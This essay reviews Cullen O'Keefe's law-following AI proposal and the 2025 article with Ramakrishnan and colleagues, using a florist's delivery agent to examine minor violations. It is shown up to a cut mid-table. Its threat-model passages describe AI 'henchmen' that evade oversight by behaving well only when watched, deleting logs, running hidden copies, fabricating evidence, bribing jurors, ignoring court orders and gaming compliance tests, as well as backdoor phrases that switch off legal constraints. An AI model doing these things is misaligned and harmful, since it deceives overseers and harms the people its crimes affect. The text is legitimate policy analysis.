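# Law-Following AI: Cullen O'Keefe, the Institute for Law &amp; AI and Minor Violations of the Law

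## The 2022 posts and the idea of an AI that follows the law

A law-following AI (LFAI) is an AI agent designed to comply rigorously with some defined set of laws. An AI agent is a system that acts as well as talks. The name also covers the policy of requiring such agents to follow the law. An LFAI would refuse to do something illegal even if the person it worked for wanted it done. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe set out the idea in four forum posts in 2022, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues later developed into a law review article, *Law-Following AI* (2025).

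Most people break minor laws without much thought. Suppose a florist's driver goes a few miles an hour over the limit on empty roads and double-parks while he runs a bouquet to the door. These are tolerated violations, illegal acts that people commit often and authorities seldom punish. If the florist replaces the driver with an AI agent, may the agent do the same? The florist is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. She wants her flowers delivered by noon and would probably like the AI to drive as the man did. An agent that is only intent-aligned, meaning that it does what its principal intends, would oblige her. A law-following AI (LFAI) might not. O'Keefe built his case around much more serious wrongs, such as bribing jurors and hiding assets, and it is awkward to apply to the florist's deliveries.

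O'Keefe received his law degree from Harvard in 2019 and then spent four and a half years in policy and legal roles at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to Lawfare's page on him. He wrote the posts while working there, and each opens with a notice that he is writing in a personal capacity. He appears to have left in April 2024, a date Gizmodo took from his LinkedIn profile. He is now Managing Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where he also leads a team called Legal Frontiers, according to LawAI's page on him. The institute grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, whose researchers studied pandemic preparedness and institutional design before deciding that AI was the most urgent legal problem of the time. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says the institute now does legal research only on AI and trains lawyers for the field.

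The first two posts appeared on 27 April 2022 on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that AI safety researchers read. The third appeared between then and 2 August, when the fourth was posted. A reader of the fourth asked for links to the others, and O'Keefe gathered all four into a sequence, *Law-Following AI* (2022), dated 4 August.

### A definition and a sketch

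*Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022) defines an LFAI as a system built to comply rigorously with "some defined set of human-originating rules". The system interprets those rules with the techniques lawyers use and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a human. It obeys them even if its principal doesn't want it to or disobedience would be advantageous. The rules can come from private agreements as well as legislatures, since two parties can make almost any rule binding between themselves by contract.

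O'Keefe contrasts law-following AI (LFAI) with intent-alignment, the aim of much alignment research at the time. Paul Christiano had defined an aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the human principal. Iason Gabriel, who writes on AI and ethics, had listed six things an agent might align with: the principal's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values. The first five concern only the relation between agent and principal, so O'Keefe counts them as forms of intent-alignment. An agent can therefore do everything its principal intends and still break the law. O'Keefe holds that this gap between intent-alignment and following the law is bad in expectation for the long-term future. He also thinks it is easier to close than the gap between intent-alignment and "moral truth", and so worth working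 on while that deeper problem remains open. He does not propose LFAI as a replacement for intent-alignment.

O'Keefe compares the ideal system to a human mover. Her principal may tell her to move a box efficiently, but she may not needlessly destroy other people's property on the way. A law-following AI (LFAI) with the same job would normally avoid knocking over a vase in its path, because the vase's owner has legal rights.

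O'Keefe would have designers make an agent follow the law "rigorously" by weighting legal risk heavily in its objective function, the formula by which it scores possible actions, so that the risk stays at an acceptable level. An agent that simply minimised lawbreaking would be too cautious to be useful. Legal risk here means the risk of breaking the law, not the risk of getting caught, since a clever agent could cut its expected liability by hiding what it did or by corrupting a trial. An LFAI aims at legality in an idealised sense, "even if it is unlikely to actually face legal consequences".

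O'Keefe then writes out a rough decision procedure. If an action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives all relevant information to a "Counselor", a human lawyer or, more likely in the long run, an automated legal expert. The Counselor estimates the consequences of a fair legal dispute in which everyone knew the facts, and the agent weighs those consequences against the benefit to its principal. If the action is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent goes ahead.

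Under this procedure, an agent driving the florist's van would refuse to go 34 miles an hour in a 30 zone, even if the police tolerate it, because speeding is clearly illegal and the agent rejects clearly illegal acts before any weighing. Stopping on a street with confusing signs is only possibly illegal, so the agent would weigh it. The Counselor would predict a modest fine, and the agent might well decide that the delivery was worth it. The procedure therefore has the slightly odd result of ruling out a trivial but certain breach while allowing a graver act of doubtful legality if the benefit is large enough. O'Keefe calls the sketch only "roughly what I have in mind", and his remark about an acceptable level of risk could be read as leaving room for the occasional small breach.

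One commenter argued that an LFAI should do no weighing and should consider only legal actions, as a chess program considers only legal moves. The commenter suspected that O'Keefe had avoided this design because the law, especially in the United States, is too complicated and overbearing for anyone to comply with fully. The commenter proposed that the AI rule out any action with, say, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and not spend long estimating that chance. This threshold gives no guidance on minor violations such as illegal parking.

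O'Keefe lists several problems that engineers would have to solve first. An agent that wants a favourable opinion has a reason to hide information from the Counselor, including what it knows and intends. Many offences depend on intent or knowledge, so someone must work out what those words mean for an AI. Judges and juries settle what standards such as "reasonableness" require only when they rule on a particular dispute, so the agent would have to act on its best guess of the ruling. Some laws also assume that whoever must follow them has a body. O'Keefe notes that courts have extended old categories to new situations before, as when California's judges applied the rules on trespass to goods to unauthorised electronic access. He also notes that an LFAI could ignore laws that do not fit it, but adds in a footnote that the case for the project depends on how many laws do apply.

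### Why an obedient agent would break the law

In the second post, O'Keefe argues that a highly capable agent with only intent-alignment would in many cases break the law for its principal. Such an agent could avoid detection by behaving well only when observed, splitting a harmful plan into innocent-looking steps, running copies of itself on distant hardware, persuading people to act for it, or deleting its logs. If investigators caught it anyway, it could still protect its principal by moving assets out of creditors' reach, overwhelming the other side with litigation, fabricating evidence, or bribing and intimidating witnesses and jurors.

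The law exists partly to make people do what they would not otherwise want to do, and it does this by penalizing disobedience. An agent that serves its principal's wishes takes those penalties into account only as far as the principal will face them. If nobody can show that the agent caused the harm, the principal faces none.

In O'Keefe's view, a court order might not stop an agent even after its lawbreaking is detected. Suppose a judge compels the principal to tell the agent to stop. An agent that follows literal instructions will stop, but under the four other kinds of intent-alignment it will probably carry on, because the principal does not really want it to stop. O'Keefe informally asked alignment researchers at OpenAI about this, and all of them agreed that such an agent would not follow an order its principal did not want followed. The judge could then threaten the principal with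 contempt of court. But American law ordinarily accepts inability to comply as a complete defence, and the principal has given the order and cannot force the agent to obey it. An agent that foresees this has no reason to stop, and its principal benefits from the disobedience.

Asset protection trusts use a similar device, under which a trustee may refuse to hand over money if a court has forced the owner to ask for it. Courts have responded by making the impossibility defence harder to use, and O'Keefe suggests weakening it for anyone who created the impossibility themselves. He doubts that judges would act before they had seen several cases of AI disobedience, and by then the earliest agents might have done considerable damage. One commenter thought even this understated the danger, because a superintelligent system that could get rid of the courts would not need to outargue them.

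The argument does not depend on the offence being large. It applies even more easily to the florist, because the police are not looking for the offence and her agent has no need to delete logs or bribe anyone. The harm is different, however, because O'Keefe worries about agents that put their principals beyond the reach of the law, which driving a van at 34 miles an hour does not do.

### Agreements between rivals

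In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe (2022) describes one consequence for agreements between rival developers or states. They might want to promise now what they will do after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas). They could agree, for instance, to share the profits and stop racing. But companies and states act only through agents. If one side cannot show that its agents will carry out the deal, the other side has little reason to sign.

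In his example, two firms, X and Y, consider splitting their profits in return for common safety measures. X fears that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could set up a second agent to earn money in secret and send cheques straight to Y's shareholders. Because the money would never pass through Y, X would struggle to claim its part even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts, which would leave X with a good claim but no affordable way to pursue it. X stays out of the deal because of these risks.

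With LFAI the firms could write a stronger contract. O'Keefe proposes six terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from will be an LFAI.
- Each firm may check this through a neutral inspector who keeps its trade secrets.
- The firms instruct these agents to treat the agreement as binding on them.
- Each firm will generally cause all its agents to give the agreement full effect.
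- Neither firm may use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both have free and equal access to it.
- Any ambiguity counts in favour of tighter constraints on the agents and their principals.

He grants that the contract would probably not be watertight. A commenter asked why inspectors who can examine an agent should not directly check that it won't harm the other side, without relying on law. The question is fair, but the inspectors would still need an agreed standard of harm, which a contract provides.

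The set of laws can be quite short for this argument to work. X needs to know that Y's agent will honour contracts, declare its earnings and not interfere with judges, but gains almost nothing from knowing that the agent never double-parks.

### Why liability for principals falls short

In *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), O'Keefe explains why he would not rely on the obvious alternative of leaving the agent unconstrained and making its owner pay for any harm. The law restrains a human agent because it can hold her directly liable for the harm she does and hold her principal vicariously liable, which means liable for someone else's act. An AI is not a legal person, so only the principal or another human, such as the developer, can pay.

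He gives several reasons for doubt. A capable agent may find it easier to evade detection than to comply. Legal scholars disagree about which theory of liability, if any, fits harm done by an AI. Vicarious liability alone would leave an AI under fewer constraints than a human in the same job, who is usually liable for her own acts as well.

He finds the fourth reason decisive. To hold a principal liable for what an agent did, courts need a theory of when the agent's conduct, and perhaps its "mental" state, breaks the law. For the threat of liability to influence the agent beforehand, the agent must apply that theory to its own plans. But an agent that can already tell whether a plan is illegal could refuse illegal plans. Having it estimate its principal's expected liability instead adds a step and allows evasion, because the agent can lower that liability by hiding evidence without making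 its conduct legal.

The two approaches differ most plainly over violations that are usually tolerated, such as double-parking. The expected penalty for double-parking is close to zero, even when no one tries to hide it. An agent that reasons from its principal's liability will therefore double-park routinely, while one that asks whether the act is illegal will not, provided that parking rules are among the laws it must follow.

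### Which laws count

That proviso came up in the comments to the first post, where a critic argued that laws are a poor way to encode what people want from an AI. Legislators write for the technology of their day, so an advanced AI might end up building starships that strictly follow modern fire codes. Asked to upload a human mind to a computer, it might treat the act as murder, as a medical procedure or as something no law covers, depending on how the laws happened to be worded. The critic also thought many laws were bad in themselves. Some make nearly everything illegal and leave the police to choose whom to arrest. The critic's examples were a bill on psychoactive substances that, taken literally, banned practically all chemicals, and loitering laws that police use only against homeless people they dislike. The critic added that people sometimes get a foolish law repealed if the authorities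 enforce it, while unenforced ones accumulate indefinitely.

O'Keefe replied that he does not argue for following all laws, which "does indeed seem both hard and unnecessary". The definition in his post was already limited to "some defined set" of rules, though he admitted that he should have made this limit clearer and had accidentally cut a clarification from an earlier draft. Designers could choose which laws belong in the set on ethical or legal grounds, and could choose differently for different systems. He thought that to defeat the proposal, the critic would have to show that the laws worth following are too few or too unimportant to bother with.

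O'Keefe also defended law as a check on rash action. He argued that a clear prohibition is some evidence that people have deliberated about an act and rejected it. If they have not deliberated about it, the uncertainty is itself a reason not to go ahead, and they can change the rule if the outcome is wrong. In the case of mind uploading, the AI would decline until its principal got the law changed or got a court to declare the act legal.

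The critic still objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is plainly a good idea, and that if the AI cares about human wellbeing, further laws can only make it worse. O'Keefe answered that the first claim fails for an AI that is intent-aligned but has no deeper moral framework, because it follows the preferences of one principal. He added that law is mostly written down, is more widely agreed on than any theory of human values, and has procedures for resolving its own contradictions. O'Keefe seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because the critic assumes an AI that serves humanity's considered wishes, while O'Keefe is worried about agents that serve a particular principal, such as a company or a florist.

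A commenter on the third post raised the opposite danger, that an AI might be too obedient, and argued that a law-abiding AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed that the matter was "tricky" and pointed to the literature on when breaking the law is morally permissible, which he said he had not had time to engage with fully. He also conceded that nobody had worked out whose law an agent should follow when it operates across borders.

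The posts do not settle the florist's case. The critic had raised unenforced laws, and O'Keefe replied about bad laws in general, calling the point "well-taken" but overstated. He did not discuss whether an act that nearly everyone commits and that is almost never punished should count as illegal for an AI. His definition has the law apply to the AI "in the same way" as to a human, which could mean the posted speed limit or the one the police enforce. The passages on idealised legality favour the posted limit. A designer could choose a set of laws that leaves out minor traffic rules, but the posts give no test for making that choice. The smallest wrong among O'Keefe's own examples is a broken vase, which differs from a minor traffic offence in that the owner would presumably object.

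In the first post, O'Keefe said that policy and technical proposals would follow, and in the comments he promised a longer defense of pointing AI systems to "(some subset of) laws." The four posts in the sequence include neither. He told a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Law-Following AI 1* that he was publishing the series as he wrote it and might turn it into a white paper once he had refined the central points.

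## The 2025 article: AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Three years later, the Fordham Law Review published the longer defence that O'Keefe had promised. He wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, and two colleagues from LawAI, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law, and that the law should require them to be designed this way.

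They were writing about agents that did not exist at the time. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. This excludes robots, so the article doesn't strictly cover the florist's van, though most of the reasoning applies to the van too.

Legal scholars had long doubted that a machine could follow the law in general, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models have removed that obstacle, since they can read statutes as written. In the test results they cite, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time on one benchmark, but models on the same benchmark recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Progress since then has supported their view. By spring 2025 a later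 OpenAI model was earning A+ grades on law school exams, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting that LawAI held in Cambridge.

### Henchmen

The article contrasts an LFAI with what it calls an AI henchman. Both are loyal to their principals, but the henchman has no objection to breaking the law as such. It breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, after allowing for the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. That risk is often too high, so a good henchman obeys many laws. The article gives the example of a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because speeding would save him only a few minutes and he could lose his whole cargo in a traffic stop.

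The smuggler may well commit fewer traffic offences than the florist's driver, so he would seem the more law-abiding of the two if judged only by speeding tickets. He differs from a law-abiding driver in his motive, which shows only when circumstances change. With no drugs in the car and no police on the road, he has no reason to keep to the limit. An LFAI would still keep to it, provided that speed limits are among the laws it must follow. A single violation doesn't make an LFAI a henchman, since O'Keefe and his co-authors are open to letting even an LFAI run some legal risk.

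An AI henchman would commit minor offences most freely, and O'Keefe and his co-authors expect customers to like this. They write that most people would be horrified if their agent seriously hurt someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it "cut a few legal corners". Each legal constraint makes an agent a little less useful to its owner, which gives developers a reason to omit such constraints.

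O'Keefe and his co-authors worry more about serious crime. An AI henchman would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence. It might have a memory that its principal could erase, and it would lack the impulsiveness that gets many human criminals caught. It could also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. In one of the article's two fictional cases, set in 2028, a criminal gang's agent finds a sixteen-year-old who has boasted online about his cryptocurrency profits. It makes fake pornography of him, threatens to send it to his family and classmates, and extorts $90,000. In the other, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival candidate, an order that human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

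### Duties without rights

An AI agent cannot yet break the law in the ordinary sense, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI is not one. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a short version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) concede that telling AIs to obey the law is currently like telling cows or rocks to obey it.

The article's solution is a new category, the "legal actor". The law makes something a legal actor by treating it as capable of acts of its own and imposing duties on it, without necessarily giving it any rights. Legal persons, such as adults and companies, have both rights and duties, but the law also gives rights to children, people in comas and even some rivers while imposing fewer duties on them than on a competent adult, or none. Duties without rights are much rarer. The only historical precedent the authors find is slavery, which they mention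 for completeness and firmly reject as a model.

They would impose duties on AI agents because an agent can read a law and change its behaviour to comply. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but the authors think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They add that without such duties, an employer could escape some of the law's demands just by replacing a human worker with an AI.

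Participants at the Cambridge workshop criticized the idea on two grounds. Some feared that calling the AI an actor would draw attention away from the companies that build it. The article had already addressed this concern by arguing that developers and principals should themselves have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Others thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer or a right to appeal. Lawfare's report accepts this point and leaves open which rights agents would need. The problem seems smaller if the developer is on trial instead, since it already has those rights and good reason to defend the agent's conduct.

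### The agent's state of mind

Many laws forbid an act only when the person has a certain state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires intent. If AI systems have no mental states, it may make no sense to say they can commit fraud.

The article replies first that the mental states in question may not require consciousness. An intention is arguably a plan, or a disposition to pursue a goal and avoid whatever would prevent it, and a system could have one without feeling anything. The second, practical reply is that courts do not have to settle what an AI really thinks, so long as they have a method of attributing mental states that protects people well.

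One such method is to rely on outward signs, as juries already do with human defendants. A court could presume that an agent knows any information someone has given it, and could treat its principal's instructions as evidence of what it intended. A court could also use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. If an agent has written that a message will mislead the buyer, this is good evidence that it knew. The authors warn that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so a lack of incriminating text proves little. They also hope that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations in terms people understand, might one day show whether the model foresaw a particular result. A court could weigh all this evidence together, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for judging corporations'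 intentions.

If none of this works, the law could drop the mental element for AI agents. The authors give the example of the offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human commits it only if he knows that the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is. An agent would breach the rule by making any such statement, even by honest mistake, which makes the rule simple to check but stricter than the one for people. The authors also suggest a softer version, under which the test is whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

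They do not choose among these options, and the workshop did not settle the matter either. Its organisers asked participants whether the law should look for someone's actual mental state or attribute whichever state best explains the behaviour. Participants split evenly on the question for humans. Most preferred some form of the second approach for AI, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

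### Compliance by design

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who writes about the internet, distinguishes four things that constrain behaviour: markets, laws, norms and architecture. A speeding fine is a legal constraint that the driver pays for afterwards, while a speed bump is an architectural one that slows him down at the time. The authors argue that because people design AI agents, they can build a similar architectural constraint into the agents themselves.

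"Law-Following AI" looks for precedents in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent only has to obey lawful instructions, and he remains personally liable if he carries out an unlawful one. The florist's driver may therefore refuse to speed, but whether he does depends on his conscience and his fear of a ticket. An AI agent has no such fear, so its designers have to give it another reason to refuse.

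Corporations and governments are also artificial, and the article points out that the law does not control them by punishment alone. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who intentionally makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company. In government, each branch can check the others, soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and the FBI generally does not hire convicted felons. The comparison with AI is loose, since corporations still break the law fairly often, and some of the measures the article lists, such as dissolving a company that repeatedly offends, apply only after the damage is done. Still, it shows that lawmakers have long considered whether powerful institutions and the people who run them can be trusted to obey the law, rather than waiting for each new offence.

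The article also draws on two legal philosophers. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. A henchman takes much the same view on its principal's behalf. The article favors an agent with what H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct, whether or not he thinks it morally right. The proposal does not depend on whether an AI can really hold this attitude, as long as designers can make it act as though it did.

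### The prison warden

"Law-Following AI" argues that the case for AI agents that refuse illegal orders is strongest in government, where officials have great power and lawsuits are a weak check on them. A human official who abuses that power at least risks prosecution, while an AI henchman would be deterred only by the risk of trouble for its boss. The paper adds that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would not.

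Their most detailed example is much more ordinary. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and his eyesight is permanently damaged.

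Suppose the state's own law makes it almost impossible to sue the state, as Alabama's does. The prisoner can still sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. States usually pay damages on behalf of their officials, so the prisoner will probably get some money.

Now suppose that an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner cannot sue the AI, because the statute applies only to a "person". He cannot sue the medical staff either, because the AI deceived them. The state itself remains immune, and it has no damages to cover because no official is liable for any. His injury is the same, but the authors conclude that he has no remedy.

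A legislature could close this gap by letting the prisoner sue the state, and the authors suggest that Congress could do the same for people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen. But money would not restore his eyesight, whereas a law-following warden would not have forged the note in the first place. Lawfare reports that workshop participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

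Another option is to keep AI agents out of government altogether. The article takes no firm position on when that would be right, but it gives reasons for doubt. Agents could make public services better and cheaper, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise private systems too complex for people to check unaided. Foreign rivals might adopt agents, leaving the United States little choice but to follow.

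### Laws or values

Intent-alignment cannot prevent any of this when the principal wants something illegal. AI developers have therefore looked for constraints that the principal cannot override. Much of the discussion has been about value-alignment, which means making an AI follow moral constraints whatever its principal intends. O'Keefe and colleagues would give priority to law-alignment, which means making an AI follow the law.

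Their main objection to value-alignment is that somebody, usually the developer, has to choose the values. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google said it had been trying to show a range of people and had not intended these results, but many critics saw a small group of employees imposing their politics on everyone else. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and independent courts review them. O'Keefe and his co-authors also repeat his earlier point that people agree more on the law than on morality, and add that legal rules are usually more precise.

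The authors concede that many immoral acts are legal, and that the law sometimes requires things people consider immoral, such as paying taxes for a programme they object to. They argue that researchers should work more on law-alignment. They do not say that it will always be enough, that it should be the only constraint beyond the principal's wishes, or that agents should do no moral reasoning of their own. Their argument from legitimacy concerns a republic, and it would carry much less weight for an agent working under a dictator who writes the laws himself.

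Law-alignment still faces the technical difficulties of alignment. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an advanced agent will follow any set of constraints, so an agent might break the law even when an honest principal has told it not to.

### Enforcing the requirement

A legislature could regulate the people who develop, possess, provide or use AI agents. It could penalise these people after an agent breaks the law, or demand evidence before the agent starts work.

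Penalties after the fact could build on existing law. Courts might treat the use of a henchman as negligence in itself, or hold principals strictly liable for their agents' wrongs, as employers often are for their employees'. Legislatures could add fines even when nobody was hurt. The authors support such measures but doubt they would be enough when the stakes are high. Besides the problem of detection that O'Keefe raised in 2022, it may be hard to prove that the agent caused the harm. Some companies will be unable to pay, or will have arranged to avoid paying. The immunities in the warden example would defeat many claims against the government.

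For the most dangerous uses, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want an agent to reach a minimum score on a law-following evaluation before anyone can deploy it. They suggest that Congress make this a condition of the money that agencies need to buy and run AI agents.

The smuggler example shows the weakness of such tests. A henchman that recognises a test has a strong reason to pass it, because its principal would lose the use of the agent if it failed, so counting violations in the test will not expose it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this among the problems still to solve, along with the possibility that someone has planted a secret phrase in the system that switches off its legal constraints. Until researchers can deal with both, a good score will be only weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it is unobserved.

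The article also suggests measures that do not depend entirely on catching the offender. Courts could let people out of disadvantageous contracts that a henchman induced them to sign. Government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that lack proof of being law-following, and manufacturers might design chips that do not run uncertified agents.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are firmest about the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They say any agent exercising these must be law-following, but they would be more relaxed about one that designs leaflets for national parks. They hold no strong view on private agents. They would prefer these to follow the law but do not necessarily want to ban those that don't, since the police and the civil courts can probably deal with much of the harm. They warn that requiring official approval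 for private agents could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty, and suggest that a lighter rule might just require developers to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably they do so.

Some workshop participants were less confident about leaving private agents to the courts. They pointed out that companies insure themselves against lawsuits, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or push them to reduce it. They added that cybersecurity insurance seems not to have improved security much. But this argument mainly concerns harms large enough for someone to sue over. The florist is a private principal whose agent has no coercive power and will rarely do anything worth a lawsuit, so her case is among those where the authors are least sure the law should require an LFAI at all.

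## How the 2025 article treats minor violations

If the florist ends up with a law-following agent anyway, because the law requires one or because she prefers it, how strict will it be about parking? The 2025 article mentions minor violations briefly in the introduction, two footnotes, the research questions near the end and the conclusion, but has no section on them.

O'Keefe and colleagues write early on that they "do not necessarily advocate that AI agents must perfectly obey literally every law". They call their claim modest in both scope (which laws an agent must follow) and demandingness (how strictly it must follow them). In one footnote they say that even an LFAI may occasionally break the law, partly because perfect enforcement, in which every breach is prevented or punished, is undesirable. In another they expect that LFAIs will sometimes need to break it. Their conclusion sounds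 stricter, since they write there that the law should expect agents to obey it "at least as rigorously as it expects humans to".

How strict the article's standard is depends on what the law expects of humans. Formally, the law expects full obedience, and a speed limit of 30 applies even on an empty road, but in practice the police ignore drivers doing 34. The footnotes suggest a standard closer to what is enforced in practice, though the words "at least" make the human standard a minimum, and a legislature could require more of an AI agent than of a human driver.

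O'Keefe took a more relaxed view in a podcast interview, *Cullen O'Keefe on the Impending Wave of AI Agents* (Frazier, DiResta and colleagues, 2025). He said that perfect obedience is unrealistic and "not how humans work", and that agents should refuse acts that are "sufficiently illegal". He wanted them to behave roughly as we expect law-abiding people to. He added that nobody thinks jaywalking is a great scandal, and that there is probably some degree of legal risk that an AI may similarly take.

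That "similarly" joins two different things. A jaywalker knowingly breaks a rule because nobody minds much, while a company lawyer who approves an untested kind of contract takes a legal risk because she doesn't know whether a court would uphold it. A designer who wants a lenient agent could let it knowingly break such rules, let it take such risks, or leave the jaywalking law out of the laws it must follow. The article supports these three kinds of leniency to very different degrees.

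### Leaving a law off the list

The 2025 article's research agenda asks which laws a law-following AI (LFAI) should have to follow. The article argues that it matters far more for AI agents to refrain from murder, and to obey the Constitution when they work in government, than to refrain from jaywalking. It says that requiring obedience to every law might be too burdensome, and cites *Over Ruled*, a 2024 book in which Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze argue that America has too many laws. O'Keefe had said much the same in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*. The article names the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) as the most important, and leaves the rest of the list to later research.

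Anyone can read a list, but it is a crude way to permit small violations because most laws cover both trivial and serious breaches. The speed limit forbids driving at 34 in a 30 zone as well as at 90, and tax law covers a forgotten twenty dollars of income as well as a hidden fortune. If a developer takes the speed limit off the list so that the florist's van can keep up with traffic, nothing else on it stops the van from doing 90. The agent would then treat speeding just as a henchman does and speed whenever that was useful.

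A more detailed list could forbid only driving more than five miles an hour over the limit. But whoever writes that list is writing a new traffic code. If the developer writes it, the article loses part of its best argument for relying on law rather than values, which is that elected legislatures make the laws. This problem mostly goes away if the legislature writes the list.

### Taking chances where the law is unclear

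The agenda also includes the question of when an agent should be able to do something that it predicts may be unlawful. The article's answer is "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws, mainly because it can be hard to tell how a law applies to particular facts. An agent that refused whenever it had any doubt could hardly draft an advertisement or a contract. Careful people routinely take such risks, so letting an agent act despite some legal doubt is the least controversial form of leniency.

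"Law-Following AI" doesn't specify what chance of illegality is acceptable, whether 5 percent or 40 percent, or how far the answer should depend on the seriousness of the offence. Presumably it should depend on it a great deal, since a one-in-ten chance of killing someone is much more serious than a one-in-ten chance of infringing a trademark.

The number of decisions also matters. A person might face a doubtful legal question a few times a month, but an agent that makes a thousand decisions a day, each with a 1 percent chance of being illegal, will break the law about ten times a day. A threshold that looks cautious for one employee could therefore be reckless for a large fleet of agents.

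None of this helps the florist much, because the violations people routinely commit are usually clear, and her driver knew that double-parking was illegal.

### Breaking a clear rule

The article addresses leniency toward minor violations such as jaywalking only in a parenthesis and some footnotes. The authors write that we do not generally expect perfect compliance with every law, "especially (but not only)" because the law can be hard to predict. The words "but not only" leave room for breaches of clear rules, and the works cited there suggest why someone might want to allow them.

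Kent Greenawalt, in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law* (1985), observed that officials adopt some rules because they are easy to draft and administer, without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. Lawmakers want safe driving, for example, but if the law only required a safe speed, drivers could dispute every ticket. Violations of a numerical limit are easier to prove, and although the limit also prohibits some safe driving, lawmakers can rely on the police to overlook that. On this view, a driver doing 34 on an empty road where the limit is 30 breaks the text of the law without doing anything its drafters cared about, and an agent that never exceeds 30 obeys a rule that nobody meant to apply in full.

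This seems to me the best argument for letting an LFAI commit tolerated violations,

 though the authors cite it without developing it. It carries over to machines better than the other usual excuses for people do. We forgive drivers partly because they are tired or late or have missed a sign, and an agent has much less need of that kind of forgiveness.

The footnote also cites Tim Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008), named for copyright infringement that the owners tolerate. Because the rights at stake are the owners' own, their tolerance looks a little like consent. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008), also on the list, is about when to use technology to enforce the law and when to limit its use.

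An LFAI doesn't commit the offence, so it needs none of the cameras and automatic fines usually associated with perfect enforcement. O'Keefe and his co-authors count this as a benefit because, if the government could trust private agents to obey the law, it could spend less on policing and would have less reason to search people's private affairs. But for every task an agent takes over, the result comes close to perfect enforcement, which they call undesirable in a footnote.

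The economist Sam Hammond put the worry more strongly on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (February 2026), where he discussed why perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian". O'Keefe had discussed the article on the same podcast the previous August. Hammond's objection is weaker against LFAIs than against cameras, at least for now, because the florist can still drive the van and double-park it herself. It gets stronger as fewer people do such jobs themselves.

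The last reason *Law-Following AI* gives is that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve. It cites Bart Custers's *The Right to Break the Law?* (2023), which argues that perfect enforcement through technology impedes legal development. This could happen because courts often reconsider a rule only after someone has broken it and contested the charge. If AI agents do most things and never break a rule, fewer such cases will arise.

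This is a weak argument for double-parking. The disobedience that changes laws tends to be open, and a van that stops illegally for two minutes and drives off changes nothing. Strict agents might even get silly rules repealed sooner. If a florist's van won't stop outside her customers' doors, she has a reason to complain to the council that she didn't have when her driver quietly ignored the rule.

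### A photograph for a slide deck

Jaywalking is an odd example for agents that, by the article's definition, work only at a computer. They could, however, commit small copyright violations. Suppose an office worker asks her agent to put a photograph from the web into a slide deck for twelve colleagues. The photographer owns the copyright and sells licences for $50. Using the picture without one is illegal unless an exception applies, such as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Plenty of people do it anyway, and photographers seldom find out.

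A henchman would compare the $50 it could save with the expected cost of getting caught. Say that a claim from the photographer would cost the company $5,000. The figures are invented, but they show how the sum works:

| Use of the photograph | Chance of getting caught | Expected cost | What the henchman does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deck | 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | Copies it |
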